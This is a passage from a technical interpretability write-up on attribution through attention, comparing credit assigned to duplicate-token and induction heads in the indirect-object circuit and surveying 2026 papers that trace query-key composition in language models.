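| Duplicate-token head L3H0 | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| Induction head L5H5 | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| Duplicate-token head L0H1 | 10.82% | 14.65% |

L3H0 and L5H5 lost almost all their credit when the prompts had no duplicate to detect. L0H1 had more credit than either on the original prompts and gained some on the prompts without duplicates, so its credit isn't evidence that it detects duplicates. Chen and colleagues suggest that first-layer heads like L0H1 act like a constant bias. Including these first-layer heads in the ranking moved the S-Inhibition heads from first to third among the Name Movers' query inputs. Comparing the two sets of prompts makes the results easier to interpret, but UNPACK doesn't otherwise need a second set, and some tasks have no suitable one.

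Contribution and causal effect also differ for individual inputs. Duplicate-token heads ranked first among the induction heads' query inputs and appeared there every time, even with first-layer heads left out. But Wang and colleagues found no significant effect in 2022 when they patched paths into those queries. A large share of credit in the query branch is therefore a reason to test for Q-composition, but it doesn't establish that the receiving head depends on it.

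### Attribution in the second half of 2026

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) still treats attention as constant when it calculates edges between features, so its graphs include value composition but not the causes of attention.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers attribution graphs of Qwen3-1.7B from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The team replaced the model's attention and MLP layers with interpretable features. For each attention feature, the interface lists the query-key feature pairs that contributed most to its attention.

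*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) splits the weight matrices themselves into small subcomponents. Those in the query and key matrices are separate nodes, so an edge's endpoint shows whether it affects the query or the key. In one example, a query subcomponent in layer 2 received strong attribution from a part of layer 1's attention output that carried information about a closing angle bracket. Two of the four active key subcomponents at the "<" token respond to opening brackets and other delimiters. The paper interprets the connection into the query as composition between two attention layers, which makes it a case of Q-composition found by attribution.
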